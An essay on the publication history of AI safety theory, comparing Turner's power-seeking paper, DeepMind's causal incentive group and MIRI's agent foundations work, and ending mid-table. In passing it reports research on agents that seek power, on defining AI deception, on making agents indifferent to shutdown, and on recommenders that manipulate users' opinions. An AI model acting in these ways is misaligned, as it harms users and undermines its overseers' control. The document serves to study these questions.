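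*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* also took a lot of work to publish. The first version went online in December 2019, two years before the NeurIPS conference. Turner has said that he was bad at writing academic papers when he started, and his thesis eventually contained 281 theorems. The paper's claims also changed. An early version said that a theorem showed far-sighted agents would usually acquire resources. A later one offered this only as a conjecture, as a critic pointed out on the online forum where Turner discussed his work. The critic was already writing about what would follow if NeurIPS or ICML accepted the paper. NeurIPS does not record submissions to other venues, so the paper may have been rejected several times in those two years or not at all. It is also unclear whether referees, forum readers or second thoughts led to the weaker claim.

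Turner's case fits the mechanism in several respects. He revised for a long time, used a framework that referees knew, and aimed at a leading conference. He also got papers into NeurIPS in three successive years from 2020, which someone indifferent to acceptance would be unlikely to do. He succeeded without a famous supervisor, but he had help from people connected to Russell's group. Of his co-authors, Rohin Shah had done his doctorate at CHAI and Andrew Critch worked there, and the acknowledgements list support from CHAI, the Long-Term Future Fund and the National Science Foundation.

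His own account of his motives only partly fits the incentives explanation. In 2022 he listed the mistakes of his doctorate. He had set out early on to become respected, had worried about votes and criticism, and had stayed with clearly bounded problems because proving new theorems felt good. He wished he had stopped working on power-seeking much sooner. This is close to what the explanation predicts, but the audience he worried about was largely on LessWrong, a forum where MIRI's researchers also posted. If that audience's approval were enough to produce conference papers, MIRI should have produced more of them.

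He has since become harsher about the result. In a note he added in May 2023 to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post about the same theory, he called it "beautiful", correct in its narrow technical claims, and "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that the theory treats reward as what an agent wants. In practice, reward is a signal that changes an agent's behaviour during training, and the resulting agent need not care about reward at all. In October 2024 he wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the NeurIPS paper in case it misled people. A researcher who had often recommended the paper to colleagues at DeepMind was more positive and said that reinforcement learning researchers took a formal NeurIPS paper more seriously than the informal essay it built on. Both can be right, because the NeurIPS referees judged whether the theorems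 were sound and new, and had no special ability to predict whether they would matter.

The papers did not hurt his career. After his doctorate he was a postdoc at CHAI, and by November 2023 he was a research scientist at DeepMind. By then he had also helped popularize a method of controlling language models that takes little compute and works by adding vectors to their internal activations, which gave DeepMind another reason to hire him.

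### Papers from a company laboratory

DeepMind researchers' salaries did not depend on peer review, but the laboratory published heavily for most of its history. Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, quotes a recollection that the early premise was "you'd only be researching". It also reports that Zeta Alpha, a company that makes AI search tools, estimated that DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022. That put it behind only Meta and Google, and ahead of Microsoft, Stanford and Berkeley.

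Publishing helped DeepMind to hire. Academics who joined could keep doing open-ended science with much more computing power. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), a former engineer says that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research laboratory. It is harder to document how much papers counted towards promotion. Researchers there could presumably also advance by building something that worked, so their incentive to publish differed from a doctoral student's.

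Causal incentive analysis developed in this setting, but it took as long as Turner's paper did to reach a main conference. The first preprint came out in February 2019. A second followed in early 2020, with Ryan Carey and Eric Langlois as its first two authors, and the group presented it at a workshop. *Agent Incentives*, which combined and revised the two preprints, appeared at AAAI in February 2021. Langlois was a doctoral student at Toronto, and he and Tom Everitt had a second paper at the same conference, about how agents respond when someone overrides their actions.

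After that the papers came regularly, many of them written by students or academics. At AAMAS 2021, the main conference on multi-agent systems, Lewis Hammond and James Fox, both doctoral students at Oxford, extended the diagrams to games. Their co-authors were Everitt and two Oxford professors, Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge. AAAI accepted three of the group's papers in 2022. Sebastian Farquhar, who was finishing a doctorate at Oxford, wrote one of them with Carey and Everitt. It suggests a remedy for recommender systems that win clicks by changing their users' opinions. Designers would train such a system only on the clicks that come from what it recommends, leaving out those that come from changed opinions.

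The next students came from Imperial College London. Francis Rhys Ward was first author of a NeurIPS 2023 paper that defines deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. Matt MacDermott was first author of a NeurIPS 2024 paper on how to measure whether a system is pursuing a goal. The measure is, roughly, how much better one can predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it is trying to achieve something. Everitt co-authored both papers.

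DeepMind's own staff led other papers. At ICLR 2024, another leading machine learning conference, Jonathan Richens and Everitt showed that an agent which copes well with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned something close to a causal model of that environment. At ICML 2025, Richens, Everitt and two DeepMind colleagues proved that an agent which can reliably achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps must contain a model of how its world behaves. They also showed that someone who observes the agent's choices can extract that model.

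Everitt co-wrote every paper in this list and was the main link between the laboratory and the universities. The students had the usual reasons to want papers. They also had a supervisor or colleague at DeepMind who was paid to think about the subject and had published at the same conferences, so both the laboratory and the students' need for papers contributed. Earlier, as a doctoral student at the Australian National University, Everitt was first author of an IJCAI 2017 paper about agents whose reward signal is corrupted, written with his supervisor Marcus Hutter and three researchers at DeepMind.

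This group's papers are better evidence for the incentives explanation than Turner's single case. They have many first authors, from at least three universities, most of whom had never worked with Russell. But every paper uses causal diagrams or decision processes that referees already knew. The group never submitted papers on topics such as logical induction, so its success can't show how much the same incentives and persistence would have helped agent foundations work get published.

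### When DeepMind made publishing harder

If safety theory reaches conferences because researchers want to publish, then a laboratory that discourages publishing should have less of it accepted. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy and said the aim was to protect the company's competitive edge.

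Nolan reports that some generative AI papers DeepMind considered strategically sensitive now had to wait six months before publication, and that it had become harder to publish studies that revealed commercially valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in products. DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. This is compatible with the scientists' account, since a company can remain committed to publishing in general while holding back the papers that matter most to its rivals.

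A theorem about causal diagrams doesn't reveal product secrets or make a product look bad, so the six-month wait should rarely apply to it, though the extra vetting could still slow it down. Safety research on actual products is more likely to be held back, because much of its purpose is to find weaknesses. Even so, Turner and colleagues at DeepMind released a paper on a project, finished in September 2025, that trained models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, to resist flattery and attempts to talk them out of their safety rules. An accompanying post on Turner's website says that simple changes to a prompt can defeat the training of even the smartest models. However, the paper was a preprint, and one release doesn't show how many other papers the company delayed or refused.

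Hiring figures also bear on whether researchers valued the freedom to publish. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks where technical staff work, supplied them to Nolan in August 2026. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. By 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people worldwide for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio was about two to one. Zeki put the 2025 ratio at 22 to one for Anthropic, 5.7 to one for OpenAI and three to one for Meta.

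Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The timing is only modest evidence for this, because the comparison starts in 2022–23, when DeepMind's rivals were much smaller, and any large employer's share would probably have fallen as OpenAI and Anthropic expanded. DeepMind's own research and engineering staff still grew by 27% a year. Zeki used public information about 20,900 people at ten companies, excluding managers and interns, and may have missed some researchers. It did not ask anyone why they moved.

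The idea that people left DeepMind for academic freedom also does not fit well with where they went. Of those who left in the year before the analysis, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI release much of their research on their own websites and put less effort into conferences than DeepMind did in its heyday. Someone whose main complaint was that DeepMind made it too hard to publish at NeurIPS would have had better options, including a university.

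In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) reports that staff who spoke to Fortune gave other reasons: aggressive offers from richer rivals, the chance to own shares in companies about to go public, frustration at falling behind, and 60-hour weeks. There was also a long dispute over military contracts. Turner resigned in June 2026, after more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, and named the company's deal with the Pentagon as the trigger. A Google spokesperson said that staff regularly move between technology companies.

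Zeki's figures also don't separate out safety theory. They show net losses of specialists in language models and computer vision, and gains in robotics and machine learning for science. The causal incentives group is a handful of people, many of them employed elsewhere, and it could have doubled or disappeared without affecting these figures.

The group's own papers are better evidence, but they do not yet cover a long enough period. The ICML 2025 paper came out after the Financial Times report, so the new rules did not block it. But submissions to that conference had closed in January, and DeepMind may have cleared the paper before vetting became stricter. In April 2025 Everitt and colleagues also posted a preprint that tests how single-mindedly language models from several companies, including Google, pursue a given goal. Settling the matter would require counting the papers the group submitted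 from the second half of 2025 onwards, together with those DeepMind held back. Even a fall in that count would be ambiguous, because by then safety researchers everywhere had strong reasons to move from theory to experiments on language models. Turner had made that switch at the end of 2022, before he joined DeepMind and more than two years before anyone reported the new rules.

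## The case for working without publication incentives: MIRI

MIRI's staff agreed with much of the incentives explanation and saw it as a reason to have at least one institute where nobody needed to publish papers. If they were right, MIRI's short list of conference papers was a foreseeable result of doing something more useful, and it is weak evidence of the quality of the research.

### Staff, money and duties in 2016

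In a fundraising appeal in autumn 2016, MIRI reported that it employed seven technical researchers and had five associates and two interns on contract. Its budget for the year was about $1.75 million, up from $950,000 in 2014, and it expected to spend $2 million to $2.2 million in 2017. Donations paid for most of this. Of roughly $1.6 million in revenue in 2015, only $167,000 came from grants. The 2016 fundraiser raised $589,248 from 251 donors, an average of about $2,350 each. Open Philanthropy also gave $500,000 for one year. It had strong reservations about MIRI's research but credited MIRI with being among the first to describe in detail the problem of giving AI the right values.

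MIRI's researchers did little of the teaching, supervising and committee work that takes up much of a professor's time, and other staff took on as much of the grant writing as they could. The operations team also booked conference travel, provided food at the office, and formatted and submitted all of MIRI's papers. Since the researchers didn't have to submit papers themselves, the effort of submitting can't explain much of the shortage of conference papers.

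MIRI's goals were distant. In 2015 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, set what he called a very ambitious benchmark, "a fully naturalized AIXI by 2020". AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learner that has unlimited computing power and stands outside the world it learns about. A naturalized version would be part of that world and subject to its limits. Someone who needed to publish two papers a year could work on this only by finding publishable parts of it.

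### MIRI's argument, step by step

Rob Bensinger, one of Soares's colleagues, saw an advantage in doing some safety research at a nonprofit. He argued that companies favour research that may make money and universities favour research that yields papers, so a problem unlikely to produce either gets little attention, however important it is.

A small nonprofit should then take the neglected problems, where a few extra people make the most difference. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, applied this reasoning to double Q-learning, which one of the funder's advisers had held up as a model of good research. Q-learning is a popular way for a system to learn from experience how valuable its options are, and double Q-learning corrects its tendency to overrate them. Soares agreed that this work was worth doing, but he expected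 the many people already working on machine learning to do it anyway, so MIRI could add little.

Experts may also neglect a problem because they have looked at it and decided that it is hopeless or does not matter. Open Philanthropy's advisers were judging MIRI's problems for a funder and did not need to get a paper or a product out of them, yet most still doubted that the problems were the right ones. Universities had not ignored the whole area either, since academics were already studying causal inference and Solomonoff induction, the theory of ideal prediction on which AIXI rests. A MIRI researcher later developed what he called Cartesian frames using objects that mathematicians already knew as Chu spaces. The argument depends on the problems being both important and neglected for bad reasons, and MIRI had to rely on its own judgement to identify such problems.

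In a public question-and-answer session in October 2016, Soares said that MIRI's work rarely suited standard journals and conferences because MIRI deliberately chose neglected problems and approached them very differently from the closest research communities. He gave the example of decision theory, where philosophers usually ask which choice seems reasonable to the person making it, while MIRI asked how to program a deterministic robot that reliably does well.

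The difference matters in Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle. A player can take a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice can cause. It recommends taking both boxes, because her choice can't change what is already in them. But someone designing a robot for this game knows that the predictor will anticipate the robot's choice. A robot that takes only the closed box leaves with $1 million, and one that takes both leaves with $1,000.

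Evidential decision theory treats a choice as evidence about the world, so its followers also take only the closed box. But it gives the wrong answer in medical versions of the puzzle. Suppose a gene causes both a harmless habit and a disease. Followers of the theory would give up the habit, although quitting wouldn't change whether they had the gene. Soares and his colleague Benja Fallenstein wanted one simple rule that would do better than causal decision theory in the first case and evidential decision theory in the second. They made progress by using causal diagrams to represent dependencies that are not causal, which Soares admitted was a strange way to do philosophy.

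He called results like this "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". He hoped that some deep problems only looked hard because the standard methods did not suit them. Another of his examples was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, studied programs that can read each other's code and cooperate if they can prove that the other will. A version of Löb's theorem makes these proofs possible, so two programs that are not identical can cooperate in a single game without becoming exploitable.

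An unusual angle can also hide weak work, because a referee who does not recognise the framework will find it hard to tell an original approach from one that overlooks a standard method. Some of the strangeness was avoidable. Soares conceded that one paper on online learning, the theory of making predictions as data arrive, used odder notation than it needed to because its authors came from outside the field. Authors who expected referees from the field would have had more reason to learn its notation. An unusual angle did not rule out publication, since MIRI's work on decision theory eventually appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

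According to this argument, if MIRI rewarded papers, its researchers would drift back towards problems that universities already covered, and there would be no reason for a separate institute. Bensinger said that MIRI would then be "better off based at a university".

He did not oppose publishing altogether. He said that MIRI planned to put more results into leading venues such as UAI, and he thought *Logical Induction* was both useful research and a good way to start academic collaborations. He thought another draft, on what MIRI called optimal predictors, was useful research but poorly suited to winning over academics, and he was unsure whether MIRI would ever revise it for publication. A researcher who needed papers would probably have either revised such a draft first or dropped the subject.

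But a group that escapes the pressure to publish may also lose the criticism from strangers that publishing brings. For example, one of Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers found gaps in a MIRI proof, and MIRI then posted clarifications. Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI for years, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he thought secretive research was significantly slower because it lacked the feedback that public research gets. He noted that some people at MIRI disagreed.

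Demski was writing about a later policy. From late 2018, MIRI did not publish new research by default, mainly for fear of helping others build dangerous AI. That goes well beyond not rewarding papers, and in 2016 MIRI was still posting most of its theory online for anyone to criticize. His complaint therefore counts against the secrecy more than against Bensinger's argument. Still, the lack of publication incentives probably made secrecy easier to adopt. A university group could hardly have done the same without harming its students' careers.

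### Simple ideas and bored referees

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had a different reason for distrusting referees. In comments that Soares appended to his own, he predicted that the techniques people eventually use to make AI safe will have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long. He expected a reviewer who has not struggled with the problem for years to think, "Oh I could have thought of that." Yudkowsky saw a difficult proof as a sign that researchers were still flailing in a subject they did not understand. If he was right, referees who reward technical difficulty will tend to favour the less useful papers.

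Yudkowsky illustrated this with the off switch. People used to joke that holding an AI's off switch might be dangerous. He thought it was progress to realize that nobody knew how to make an agent indifferent to being switched off. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, made an early proposal that completely failed to work. Yudkowsky still counted it as a real advance, because a student who knew about it would at least see that there was a problem to solve.

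Soares made a similar point about two of the papers that led to *Logical Induction*. One gave a method that respects logical relations between claims, so that if two statements can't both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1. The other gave a method that learns from patterns. After seeing enough digits of pi, it should consider a distant digit as likely to be a 5 as a 3. Neither result was hard to get, and one of the proofs took less than a week. Soares was instead impressed that Scott Garrabrant, the main author of both, had noticed that a reasoner needs both abilities and that the obvious ways of achieving them conflict. *Logical Induction* later reconciled them. A referee who saw only one of the earlier papers would probably have missed the importance of what Garrabrant had noticed.

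Yudkowsky's claim has two weaknesses. First, simple ideas do get through peer review when they come in a familiar form. IJCAI accepted the Berkeley off-switch paper, whose central idea can be stated in one sentence. Second, Judea Pearl published his complicated theorems about causal models as well as the simple idea of such a model. Yudkowsky contrasted the two, but the theorems presumably helped to persuade other people that the idea was worth having.

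The claim is also very hard to test by peer review. Yudkowsky would expect reviewers to find a profound idea obvious, but they find trivial ideas obvious too. Only later use can show whether an idea was profound or trivial, and that may take decades.

### Gregory Lewis's objections and his bet

Gregory Lewis had been disappointed by MIRI's lack of tangible achievements since 2012. In 2016 he pressed MIRI's staff about their publications and Open Philanthropy's critical assessment in the comments under MIRI's fundraising appeal. He worried that the research would do little to reduce the risk from AI and that it was unimpressive even as research. The first worry bothered him less, because he could see the value of people trying different approaches in such an obscure subject.

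Lewis accepted that MIRI might not be trying to produce academic papers. But there was also little sign of interest from industry, or of endorsement or collaboration from academics. Much of MIRI's defence doesn't answer this criticism, because a decision not to pursue papers can explain why there were few of them, but not why few experts who read the work admired it.

Soares answered that the experts lacked the background. He said MIRI had been thinking about these problems for more than a decade, so its choices rested on long chains of reasoning that it had not yet written down. Lewis was unconvinced. Open Philanthropy's reviewers included two people who had worked with MIRI, Daniel Dewey and Paul Christiano, and Dewey had spent more than 100 hours trying to understand the value of the research. Lewis could hardly imagine a fairer review. He wrote that blaming the result on a lack of understanding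 made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

Soares took some of the blame. Dewey had kept asking which specific failure of an advanced AI each line of research would prevent. Soares tried to answer, when he should have said at once that MIRI mostly did not choose its research that way. Halfway through, Dewey wrote up what he had learned, and they found that they had misunderstood each other on many points. Soares also accepted that a cautious donor would be right to wait for clearer successes.

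If more than 100 hours of a sympathetic specialist's time were not enough, a conference referee's afternoon would not be either. MIRI could therefore expect rejections whether its ideas were deep or poor, which makes a rejection weak evidence either way. But outsiders then have nothing else to go on. An independent researcher who worked on similar problems later made the same point in MIRI's defence, saying that the field had no shared standards for judging work, that most people in it thought most of the others were going about it all wrong, and that any credibility a paper conferred would probably be fake. That is a good reason to skip peer review, but also for donors to hesitate.

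Lewis backed his opinion by betting Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy would not view MIRI's research more favourably in its next review, with the loser paying a charity of the winner's choice. Lewis lost, and Shulman chose MIRI as the charity.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the funder's change of view to a very positive review of the work on logical induction, written by an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's research. It gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, slightly more per year than CHAI's first grant. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) also credits the logical induction paper with improving the funder's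 opinion.

This is probably the best outside evidence for MIRI's way of working. *Logical Induction* was a poor fit for the large conferences, but a leading expert thought very highly of it. However, the evidence comes from one anonymous reader, and Open Philanthropy said it would not normally make such a grant on the basis of one review. It also said that, on balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the research. It was less worried than in 2016 that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had since made several others in the field. Lewis lost his bet, but his doubts about the research remained reasonable.

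The exchange also suggests that donors could bring back some of the pressure MIRI had hoped to avoid. Four days before the 2016 fundraiser was due to end, it had raised about $384,000, which Soares estimated was 35% to 60% of what he would have expected from earlier years. Lewis suspected that Open Philanthropy's criticism had discouraged donors. There were other possible reasons, and late donations made up the shortfall. But MIRI's appeal mentioned two papers in "a top AI venue", so its staff evidently thought acceptances would impress donors.

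### How much MIRI produced

Lewis asked why MIRI had not sent Open Philanthropy the papers that academics would like best. Soares replied that MIRI had few to choose from, because it had released only ten papers directly related to its research agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. He added that MIRI had sent one paper written with academics in mind, on the grain of truth problem, but Open Philanthropy had left it out because it did not meet other criteria.

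MIRI's ten papers in 15 months, including preprints as well as published work, come to eight a year. That is a little over one a year for each of the seven technical staff it had in autumn 2016, or a little over half a paper a year for each of all 14 researchers and contractors. The true rate was somewhat higher, because MIRI had fewer staff for much of the period.

An outsider who looked into the figures estimated that Norwegian computer scientists published about 0.5 to 1 paper per person per year. He thought MIRI was roughly on par, counting only its peer-reviewed technical work, though he called the comparison very broad. Another commenter disagreed, saying that AI research groups with much smaller grants published more. MIRI's own list for 2016 gives some support to both views. Four papers on it were published at UAI or, later, in a logic journal, which is 0.57 papers per person for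 a staff of seven. But Armstrong co-authored one of the UAI papers, and Lewis understood that FHI paid most of Armstrong's salary. Without that paper, the figure falls to 0.43.

These rates are low for a well-funded group but not extraordinary. MIRI's researchers wrote papers at something like a normal rate, but unusually few of them appeared in the main AI conferences. Soares mentions reviews from IJCAI in passing, so MIRI had submitted at least one paper to a leading general conference. The freedom from incentives may therefore have had less effect on the number of papers than on their subjects, how researchers wrote them, and how hard anyone tried again after a rejection.

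### What became of agent foundations

Agent foundations was MIRI's main research focus for only about four years. In 2017, according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the institute moved its main effort to new research directions that involved much more engineering. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed". The outcome also affected agent foundations, as MIRI began to scale back its alignment research as a whole in late 2020 and 2021. The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI made no effort to expand it. In 2023, the institute turned to public warnings and governance research.

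At the end of June 2024 the team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI. In its newsletter, MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" but explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such research would yield significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. MIRI had considered keeping the team as a separate group with its own restricted funding but decided against it.

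The decision exposes a risk in MIRI's arrangement that its defenders had not discussed in 2016. The researchers did not have to please referees, but they depended on two people staying hopeful about the work. A tenured professor can usually keep working on a subject after the university loses interest in it, but the MIRI team had to look for new jobs and grants. A longer publication record in known venues would presumably have helped with both.

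MIRI has since grown and changed its purpose. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, four times its 2016 budget. Its main teams now work on communications and governance, though it still supports a small amount of technical alignment research. In September 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the anniversary of the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares warn that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The three also gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book. One MIRI employee, speaking for himself, has called the old agent foundations team a "slam dunk" whose ideas became basic to discussions of agency in AI. He is not a neutral judge, and even if the team had that influence, its work may not have made any AI system safer.

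Research on agent foundations continues outside MIRI. About a month after losing his job, Demski was applying for grants and asking readers to support him by subscription. He planned to keep working on what he calls tiling agents, the problem of finding the conditions under which a self-modifying AI will preserve the properties that make it safe. He also wanted to work more openly than he had at MIRI, and said this might include writing academic papers.

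## The work itself: what referees wrote about each side's papers

The simplest explanation of MIRI's record is that referees thought its papers weaker than Berkeley's, and would have thought so wherever the authors worked. If so, MIRI's papers should have had faults that Berkeley's did not. Testing this requires referees' reports, which most conferences keep confidential. However, NIPS posted the reports on papers it accepted, Open Philanthropy commissioned expert reviews of MIRI's research in 2016, and a referee and a rejected author have each described how philosophy journals handled an unorthodox decision theory.

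### What NIPS referees made of the Berkeley papers

The four reports NIPS posted on the CIRL paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are surprisingly lukewarm. The most favourable referee thought the model was novel, and useful wherever a machine can interact with the person teaching it. But the experiment, a simulated navigation task with no real data, did not convince this referee that the model would work in practice.

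Another referee's opinion was "quite mixed". This referee liked that one framework covered several kinds of teaching, and liked the insight that a person who knows how the robot learns may teach it better by not demonstrating the task perfectly. However, the theoretical results seemed "quite straightforward" to the referee, who also found some proofs vague and said that the paper and its supplement explained a central definition differently. The referee also wondered whether CIRL had beaten the older method in the experiment only because the robot saw a single demonstration.

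Another referee, who also found the theory not particularly deep, reasonably concluded that the paper's value depended on whether the model described situations that matter. That was not easy to judge, since the first example did not appear until page six. The referee asked for an example much earlier and for some important real-world cases, but praised the discussion of earlier research as very comprehensive.

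The harshest referee doubted both the technical quality and the novelty, and objected to two proofs. One was for the theorem that turns the two-player game into a problem for a single decision-maker. The theorem uses an imaginary coordinator who does not know what the human wants. The coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule, such as "make staples if you prefer staples, and otherwise make paperclips". Since the coordinator chooses everything, it is the only decision-maker. In one step of the proof, the robot simulates this coordinator. The referee thought that this contradicted the paper's definition, and called the proof "either wrong or not clear enough". Later papers on CIRL built on the theorem, so the fault was probably in the explanation.

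This referee read the supplement unusually closely. In *Concluding Thoughts on Reviewing for NIPS 2016* (2016), one of that year's reviewers complained that almost all the others admitted they had not completely checked the proofs.

NIPS accepted the paper anyway. It published neither the scores nor the area chairs' reasons, so we can only guess why. The most likely reason is novelty. Two years earlier, the conference's program chairs had searched the reports on borderline papers for signs of a new direction, and they were prepared to forgive a weak evaluation if they found any. Three of the four CIRL referees welcomed the model. The area chairs could also see Russell's and Abbeel's names, which may have helped the paper, given such mixed reports.

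None of the four referees mentions AI safety. The closest any of them comes is a request to explain the analogy with King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for and regretted it. The referees treated CIRL as a paper about teaching robots, which fits Hadfield-Menell's recollection that he could not have got some of his motivation through peer review at the time.

The group's next NIPS paper, a year later, was received more warmly. NIPS's *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) reproduces three reports on the paper, which is about a robot that treats its stated reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted. One referee called the formulation elegant, recommended acceptance, and praised the paper for offering new perspectives on "the value alignment problem", the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. This referee thought the experiments, again toy examples, were suitable as illustrations,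 but would have liked to see a realistic task with a reward that came from a person. Another found the paper well written and relevant to the real world, but was confused by a drawing of a race meant to illustrate a badly designed reward.

The remaining referee feared "substantial confusion here at the core idea of the whole paper". The robot works out what the designer wanted with Bayes' rule:

P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

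Turning the right-hand side into probabilities requires dividing by its total over all possible true rewards. The submission instead described a total over all possible *stated* rewards. That total also enters the calculation, because the probabilities of the stated rewards must add up to 1 for any given true reward, but the submission had not made clear which total was which. The referee suspected that only the notation was at fault, and after reading the reply, understood what was meant and changed the score, presumably upwards. Replies had rarely changed scores at NIPS the year before, but a few lines of algebra could settle this objection.

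All seven reports concern accepted papers, so they don't show what referees wrote when they rejected Berkeley's work. The best evidence of that is a CHAI paper that ICML rejected in 2018. Its first author, who began it as an undergraduate intern, recounts what happened in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*. He and Hadfield-Menell wanted to drop CIRL's assumption that people already know what they like. Someone who has never eaten durian has to try it to find out, and a robot helping this person should allow for that. Two robotics professors were also co-authors.

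ICML rejected the paper, although it came from Berkeley and had experienced co-authors. The referees objected that the framework was supposed to be general, but most of the experiments covered one simple setting, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. They asked what readers were meant to learn and whether any theorem supported it. Many also misunderstood which part of the problem the learning algorithm was solving. The first author admits that he left much of the writing to the last two or three days. After the rejection, he cut the paper down to the simple setting, added theorems and sent it to HRI, a smaller conference on human–robot interaction, which accepted it for 2019. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, he writes that most of the paper apart from its main result was there, if anything, to prove competence. He also regrets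 not mentioning CIRL, an omission he calls an overreaction to referees.

Framework papers seem to run into this problem regularly. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (NeurIPS 2020) unified several kinds of reward learning, and according to the conference's summary, its referees at first wondered whether it was closer to a literature review. They changed their minds after the authors' reply and a discussion among themselves, and the conference accepted the paper.

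### Open Philanthropy's experts on MIRI

No comparable set of conference reports on MIRI's work is public. The nearest substitute is the review that Open Philanthropy organised in 2016 while deciding how much money to give the institute. MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, four about logical uncertainty and one about self-reference.

Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the four written results. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student from outside. MIRI had not written up the fifth result, an early form of logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential. Only Christiano and Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, heard a presentation of it and reviewed it. The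 process ended with a day-long meeting of the advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff.

The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also strongly agreed that the work was unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Today's leading systems all come from deep learning, so that criticism has held up. Before settling on $500,000, Open Philanthropy had considered about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

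*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar, did impress its outside reviewer. It is about HOL, a program for constructing and checking mathematical proofs. An AI that rewrites itself would ideally be able to trust the proofs its successor will produce, but Gödel's theorems rule out complete self-trust. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a limited version. The reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done this, although the pair had not yet tried it on a realistic program or built a working checker for the proofs it deals with.

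Kumar was a major contributor to HOL, and the paper had already passed peer review at a theorem-proving conference. According to Soares, it also left out nearly all of the AI motivation. An expert could therefore approve of MIRI's self-reference research when one of a paper's authors worked in the expert's field and the paper kept to that field's concerns.

The reviewers were harder on *Inductive Coherence*, the forerunner of *Logical Induction* that dealt with logical relations between claims. One questioned whether the paper set the right requirements for a good reasoner, and thought the work had moved away from its own motivation. Another wanted natural examples in which the new method gives sensible probabilities and older ones do not. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers objected that the paper's guarantee applies only in the long run. A system could satisfy it and still be certain of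 something it had not proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time.

Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness, and gave an example in his reply. The usual formulation of arithmetic has infinitely many axioms. If a method treats them as independent and gives each a 99% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is zero, and the method can never reason from the assumption that arithmetic holds. The example is short and clear, and including it would have improved the paper.

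*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, which is about making predictions when the results may arrive very late, did worst. An outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof, complained that the paper reinvented an existing framework with unclear notation, and asked why it had not used the simplest standard method. That method combines the predictions of several experts and gives more weight to those who have been right more often. Soares answered that the paper contains an example designed to show that this method fails. In the example, one toss of a fair coin settles a whole run of observations. After a long run of heads, the method puts almost all its weight on the expert who always predicts heads, although that expert got only one toss right.

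If Soares was correct, a qualified reviewer who had checked the proofs closely still missed the point of the example, and busy conference referees would probably have missed it too. But the authors were partly to blame, because they had written about online learning in a way that people in that field found hard to follow. Another outside reviewer thought the conclusions added very little to existing knowledge, because the setting was too general for anyone to prove much about it. Soares called that review "quite good" and accepted nearly all of it.

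Unlike conference referees, these reviewers were advising a funder, so none of them had to accept or reject anything, and they knew whose work they were reading. One professor, who had looked at two or three other MIRI papers "not very carefully", wrote that the authors were "smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities". The professor was enthusiastic about the general area, but this remark is about a group of people as much as a paper, and double-blind review exists partly to keep such opinions out. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the subject.

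### Soares's forecasts

Before the reviews came in, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict them. He estimated the chance that outside reviewers would consider each paper bad, good or "meh".

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | Outside reviewers' opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
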